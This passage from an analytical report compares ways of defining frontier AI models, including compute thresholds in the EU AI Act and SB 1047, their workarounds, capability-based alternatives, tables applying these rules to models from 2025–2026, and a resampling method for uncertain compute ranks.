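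### Inference and workarounds

Ansari (2026) objects in *Beyond Training* that the thresholds impose no duties for compute used after training. He cites four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more inference compute. The last needs no additional training compute. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts. He gives no measurement to support this hundredfold reduction, so it is best read as an illustration.

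These methods also weaken the claim that thresholds are hard to game, because it assumes that a developer who cuts compute keeps the same methods. Cohere warns that thresholds could encourage developers to cut compute by changing methods.

Transformer replies that a law could also count reinforcement learning or inference compute, or cover any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. Some versions of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, included such a capability clause. Transformer admits that this is "a bit of a fudge". A capability clause also loses part of the appeal of a compute threshold, since nobody can check a model's capabilities before it exists.

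### A fixed number ages in two directions

As methods improve, models well below a fixed compute threshold gain the capabilities it originally marked, which is a reason to lower it. MIRI cites earlier work estimating that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which is half the rate Ho and colleagues estimate. Even at that slower rate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in one year would take 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP two years later.

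Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise the threshold. As chips get cheaper, smaller companies cross the same threshold and have to bear its costs. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are less dangerous than they feared, and society may get better at coping with attacks and failures. Transformer favors a threshold that rises slowly, so that only a handful of the largest developers have to comply, but it leaves open whether that would still be right in the long term.

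The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. This wording leaves open whether the threshold should rise with the size of the largest training runs or fall with the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) worked with outside experts on ways to decide which models pose systemic risk. One of the six resulting reports is about compute thresholds, but the threshold itself has not changed.

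### California's advice not to use compute alone

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. In his veto message, Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computation at all, or on a model's actual risks. After the veto, he asked a group of academics for advice, which led to *The California Report*.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute "should not be used alone" and that, if regulators use it at all, it works best as a low-effort initial filter. They accept many of the criticisms above and add that different kinds of models, such as those for text and video, use very different amounts of compute. Their examples of the most capable models in March 2025 include DeepSeek's R1, which is below both thresholds.

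Bommasani and colleagues would start from what a law is trying to achieve. A law against misuse could use tests of dangerous capabilities, and one about large-scale disruption could count users. They then ask when a quantity becomes known, how easily it can be measured, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute has the advantage of being known early. Capability tests fit the aim of preventing misuse more closely, but it is unclear which ones are trustworthy enough. Counting users is difficult for open-weight models, because their developers may not know how many people use them. Bommasani and colleagues reject company size as a criterion, because small companies like DeepSeek can build influential models.

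The group received over 60 responses to its draft. All the respondents who discussed compute thresholds acknowledged serious flaws, but some still considered the thresholds necessary, while others wanted the report to dismiss them more firmly. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that laws let regulators replace the metric as well as update the number. This would help when a threshold becomes outdated, since no single compute figure can track both the largest training runs and a fixed level of capability.

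### Which mistake costs more?

Catching a harmless model leads to some unnecessary testing and paperwork, but a dangerous model that the threshold misses may do harm before anyone tests it. Suppose that testing a model costs $1 million and that finding a dangerous one in time prevents $1 billion in damage. Testing is then worthwhile if more than one model in a thousand is dangerous, even if almost all the models tested are harmless.

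The same reasoning limits how low a threshold should go. In mid-2025, Epoch AI knew of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and at least 324 that had probably passed 10^23. At the invented costs above, testing the additional 291 models would cost $291 million. That would pay off only if regulators thought there was at least a 29 percent chance of finding a dangerous model among them.

Lowering the threshold for one type of model brings fewer models under regulation than lowering it for all. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general threshold of 10^26 operations but used 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. MIRI proposes much stricter limits because it thinks missing a dangerous model could be catastrophic. Its proposed international agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22.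 The ban would have covered both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

False alarms burden developers more under the AI Act than under a threshold used only as a filter. The developer of a model with systemic-risk status must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft or attack. Developers can contest the status only in exceptional cases. Heim and Koessler still consider the Act largely consistent with their approach, because much of this work is finding out how risky the model is.

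The Act also lets the Commission correct misses by designating a model at any level of compute. A law that defines a frontier model only by 10^26 FLOP excludes every model below that number, whatever the model can do. Designation depends on someone noticing the model first. That should be fairly easy for an open-weight model like Kimi K2.5, which outside researchers can test as soon as it is released. It is much harder for a model that a company uses only internally, which a regulator may first hear about from the developer's own notification.

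## Which definition of the frontier suits which purpose?

Studies of chips and electricity should define the frontier by training compute, and studies of progress should use the models that set capability records. Rules about risk need a broader capability test that also includes models somewhat behind the leader. These capability definitions select very different numbers of models. Of 24 models released in the summer of 2026, one set a record on the ECI, ten were within seven points of the leader, and 22 were better than any model from a year earlier.

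### The alternatives to a compute flag

The strictest capability definition includes only record-holders, the models with the highest index score at release. Epoch AI lists 13 record-holders on the ECI from September 2024 to June 2026, and ten of them are OpenAI's, so a study of record-holders would mostly cover one company's models. A model can also set a record partly through a lucky score. *How far behind are open models?* calls this a winner's-curse bias and notes that it could favor closed models if testers run more of them. If four equally capable models each have a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

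A margin rule also includes models within a set number of points of the leader. This avoids excluding near-ties, but someone has to choose the margin. A seven-point margin equals six months of progress at the current rate of 14 points a year, but 14 months at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI gives for non-reasoning models.

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit funded by AI companies, defines a frontier model in *Our mission* as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum made the definition broad so that more companies could contribute to its work. The definition doesn't specify whether a model qualifies if it outperforms the others on some benchmarks but not all.

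Under this test a model can lose its frontier status, whereas Epoch AI's flag depends only on the ranking at release. Kimi K2.5 qualified, judged by the ECI, when it came out in January 2026. It stopped qualifying on 7 August, when the higher-scoring GPT-5 had been available for a year.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of AI developers and use nearly the same definition. Theirs covers general-purpose AI that is at most a year behind the best available systems across many general benchmarks. It differs mainly in including whole systems, such as a model combined with tools, as well as models. They acknowledge that very few systems would be in scope if progress slowed. In the summer of 2026 the leader was about 15 ECI points ahead of the best year-old model, but that gap would be only 6 points if progress slowed to 6 points a year.

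Effective compute, which adjusts training compute for efficiency, looks like a compromise between the two approaches, but it depends heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency gains. Kimi K2.5 was trained with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and came out 2.9 years after GPT-4. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, that training compute would be equivalent to about 10^27 FLOP with the methods of GPT-4's time. If it falls threefold a year, the equivalent would be only 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

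Besides being uncertain, a single rate for the whole field multiplies the compute of all models released on the same day by the same number, so it hardly changes the order within a release cohort. Grok 4 would still be about 30 times ahead of Kimi K2.5 in adjusted compute. Estimating each model's efficiency from its own test scores would avoid this, but the result would be a capability ranking expressed in FLOP.

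Some definitions apply to companies instead of models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), member firms must show that they have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. This criterion still requires a definition of a frontier model, and it is little help in classifying any particular model, since leading companies release small, cheap models too. Other rules use revenue or spending. Brundage and colleagues note that regulators use such proxies more often than capability because they are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

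| Definition | Rule | Data needed | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-holders | Highest index score at release | Index scores and release dates | Few models, and a bias toward lucky scores |
| Margin | Within a set number of points of the leader | Index scores and release dates | The margin is arbitrary |
| Frontier Model Forum | Outperforms all models widely deployed for 12 months | Benchmark or risk-test results and deployment dates | No rule for mixed results |
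| Brundage and colleagues | No more than a year behind the state of the art | Results on a broad suite of benchmarks | Misses narrow but dangerous systems |
| Effective compute | Compute multiplied by efficiency passes a line | Compute and efficiency estimates | Efficiency is a field-wide guess or comes from test scores |
| Developer | The company can build or deploy frontier models | Evidence about the company | Says little about individual models |
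| Spending or revenue | The amount passes a line | Accounts or cost estimates | Includes expensive failures and misses cheap successes |

### Three definitions applied to one summer

The next table applies three of these rules to the 24 models released between 1 June and 13 August 2026 that have an ECI score in Epoch AI's September edition. The 12-month test here uses only the ECI and counts a model as widely deployed from its release date. The score to beat was 147.1 (o3) at first, 147.5 (o3-pro) from 10 June and 150.0 (GPT-5) from 7 August.

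| Models | Record at release | Within 7 points of the leader | Better than all year-old models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max, GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, Muse Spark 1.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, Muse Spark 1.1, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code, Inkling-Small, Inkling, Qwen3.7-Plus, MiniMax-M3 | No | No | Yes |
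| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Nemotron 3 Ultra | No | No | No |

The record rule excludes Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are within 1.5 points of Fable 5 and statistically hard to distinguish from it. The margin rule includes models from six developers, and the 12-month test includes models from eleven. Narrowing the margin to five points would leave only Fable 5, Opus 5, Sol and Terra. A developer-based definition that covered Google would include Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which fails all three tests.

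Several models are close to a cutoff. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and Muse Spark 1.2 miss the seven-point margin by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in their scores. MiniMax-M3 beats o3 by 0.7 points, but if their errors are independent, the chance that it is the better model is only about 60 percent.

The rules were even less selective a year earlier. All 28 ECI-scored models released between July 2025 and January 2026 pass the 12-month test, including OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b, while 22 meet the margin rule and four meet the record rule. The 12-month test is too broad for someone who needs a short list of leading models, but that breadth can be useful for regulation.

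### Matching the definition to the question

The compute flag is best for studying hardware and energy demand, because a training run uses power even if the resulting model is disappointing. A researcher can also rank models by power draw, which Epoch AI calculates from the number of chips, their rated power, and overheads for the servers and data center. Epoch has power values for only 783 of its 3,731 models, compared with 1,429 for training compute, so a power ranking would omit even more models than a compute ranking.

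A researcher studying how expensive the largest training runs are becoming should select models by compute. Selecting by capability is better for estimating how much a developer has to spend to compete with the best models. Selecting by recorded cost is rarely practical, because Epoch AI has cost estimates for only 225 models.

Record-holders are a reasonable choice for measuring the speed of progress, and Epoch AI fits its ECI trend to them. The trend depends on when the best available score rises, so leaving out near-ties does little harm. Lucky scores also matter less, because the bias they introduce, if it stays about the same size, raises the whole line without making it steeper. But a single record can mean very little, as when GPT-5 Pro set one by beating GPT-5 by 0.3 points.

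A study of how capabilities spread to open-weight models should measure how long an open model takes to reach a capability that a closed model already has. A record-holder set isn't enough for this, because it leaves out the open models that catch up later. The choice of index also matters. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on the general ECI for early 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months on its cybersecurity index in October 2026. The difference may come partly from the dates and methods, but a study of who can obtain hacking tools should use the cybersecurity figure.

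A definition meant to cover risks needs to be broad and use more than one test, since a model doesn't have to be the best in the world to be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues accept that their definition misses systems that score poorly on general benchmarks but have a dangerous specialty, such as a model trained on particular kinds of data. They suggest several thresholds, any one of which would be enough: one for general capability and others for specific risks. This would cover more models than requiring them to pass every test, as SB 1047 would have done with compute and cost.

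A broad definition will catch many harmless models, so the burden on developers should vary. Brundage and colleagues recommend a basic level of audit for frontier AI in general and a more demanding one for the companies closest to the state of the art. They also suggest letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions.

### A procedure for using Epoch AI's flag

A researcher who wants to use the flag can check how much the result depends on it in five steps.

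1. **Save the file and record the download date and N.** Because Epoch AI has changed N, recompute the ranking at each release date from the compute column to be sure of the rule. The "Base model" column helps to find versions that share a training run.
2. **Report how many models have no compute value.** Count them within the sample, by year and by open or closed access. The figure for the whole database, 62 percent, says little about the newest closed models, where the gaps matter most.
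3. **Drop compute values inferred from benchmarks.** The estimation-method column can list several methods, so look for entries that combine benchmarks with something else. Rank the models before dropping these entries, because removing a large model first would move a smaller one into the top N. Then repeat the ranking without them as a check.
4. **Rerun the analysis with a capability-defined set.** Use a single edition of the index and a set of about the same size. If one set has five models and the other has twenty, the results may differ because of the size alone.
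5. **Report both results.** If they disagree, state the definition along with the finding, for example "the cost of the largest training runs" instead of "the cost of frontier models".

The open-weight share of the frontier depends on which models are in the sample as well as how they are ranked. Epoch AI's May 2026 table includes fifteen models from July 2025 to January 2026 with both a compute estimate and an ECI score. Of these, two of the top five by compute are open-weight, as are three of the top five by ECI. But when models from the same months without a compute estimate are included, none of the top five by ECI are open-weight. Requiring a compute estimate excluded most of the leading closed models, so ranking the remaining models by ECI overstates the open-weight share of the capability frontier.

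### Handling uncertain ranks

A yes-or-no flag hides the uncertainty in the compute estimates. A researcher can show it by drawing a random compute value for each model, flagging the top N, and repeating this thousands of times. Each draw is

drawn compute = estimate × 10^(s × z)

where z is a random number from a standard normal distribution and s is 0.30 for "Confident" estimates, 0.61 for "Likely" and 0.91 for "Speculative". These are the standard deviations implied by Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals. The share of draws in which a model makes the top N then replaces the flag. With 10,000 draws, random variation in this share is at most about half a percentage point.

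This example assumes that ten of the large training runs in Epoch AI's May 2026 table were the whole field when OpenAI released GPT-5. With many draws, the shares approach the values below.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Grade | Top five by estimate | Share of draws in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | Yes | 86% |
| GPT-4.5 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Likely | Yes | 91% |
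| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | Yes | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | Yes | 54% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Confident | Yes | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | No | 36% |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Confident | No | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7 × 10^25 | Speculative | No | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | No | 25% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | No | 25% |

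Only three of the five flags are reasonably safe. Llama 3.1-405B is flagged on the central estimates but makes the top five in only a third of the draws, slightly less often than two Claude models with lower estimates. In most draws, at least one model whose compute is poorly known lands far above its estimate and pushes Llama out. The Claude models do this more often because their intervals are wider.

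The grades may be too coarse. Meta published Llama's parameter and token counts, so the error in its compute estimate is probably much smaller than a factor of three. If the estimate were exact, Llama would make the top five in about a quarter of the draws.

Estimates that depend on the same assumption, such as one about chip utilization, share its error, so each draw should apply one random error to all of them. Models without a compute value need a separate check, which is to run the analysis once with all of them above the cutoff and once with all of them below it. If the conclusion holds in both cases, the missing values don't matter much for it.

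The same draws can also give a range for the study's main result. To estimate cost growth, for example, a researcher would select the top N in each draw, calculate the growth rate, and report the median and the range containing 90 percent of the results.

Capability ranks need similar treatment. Epoch AI compares models within the same resampled version of the index, which preserves the errors their scores share. Drawing each score independently from its published interval is easier but ignores those shared errors.
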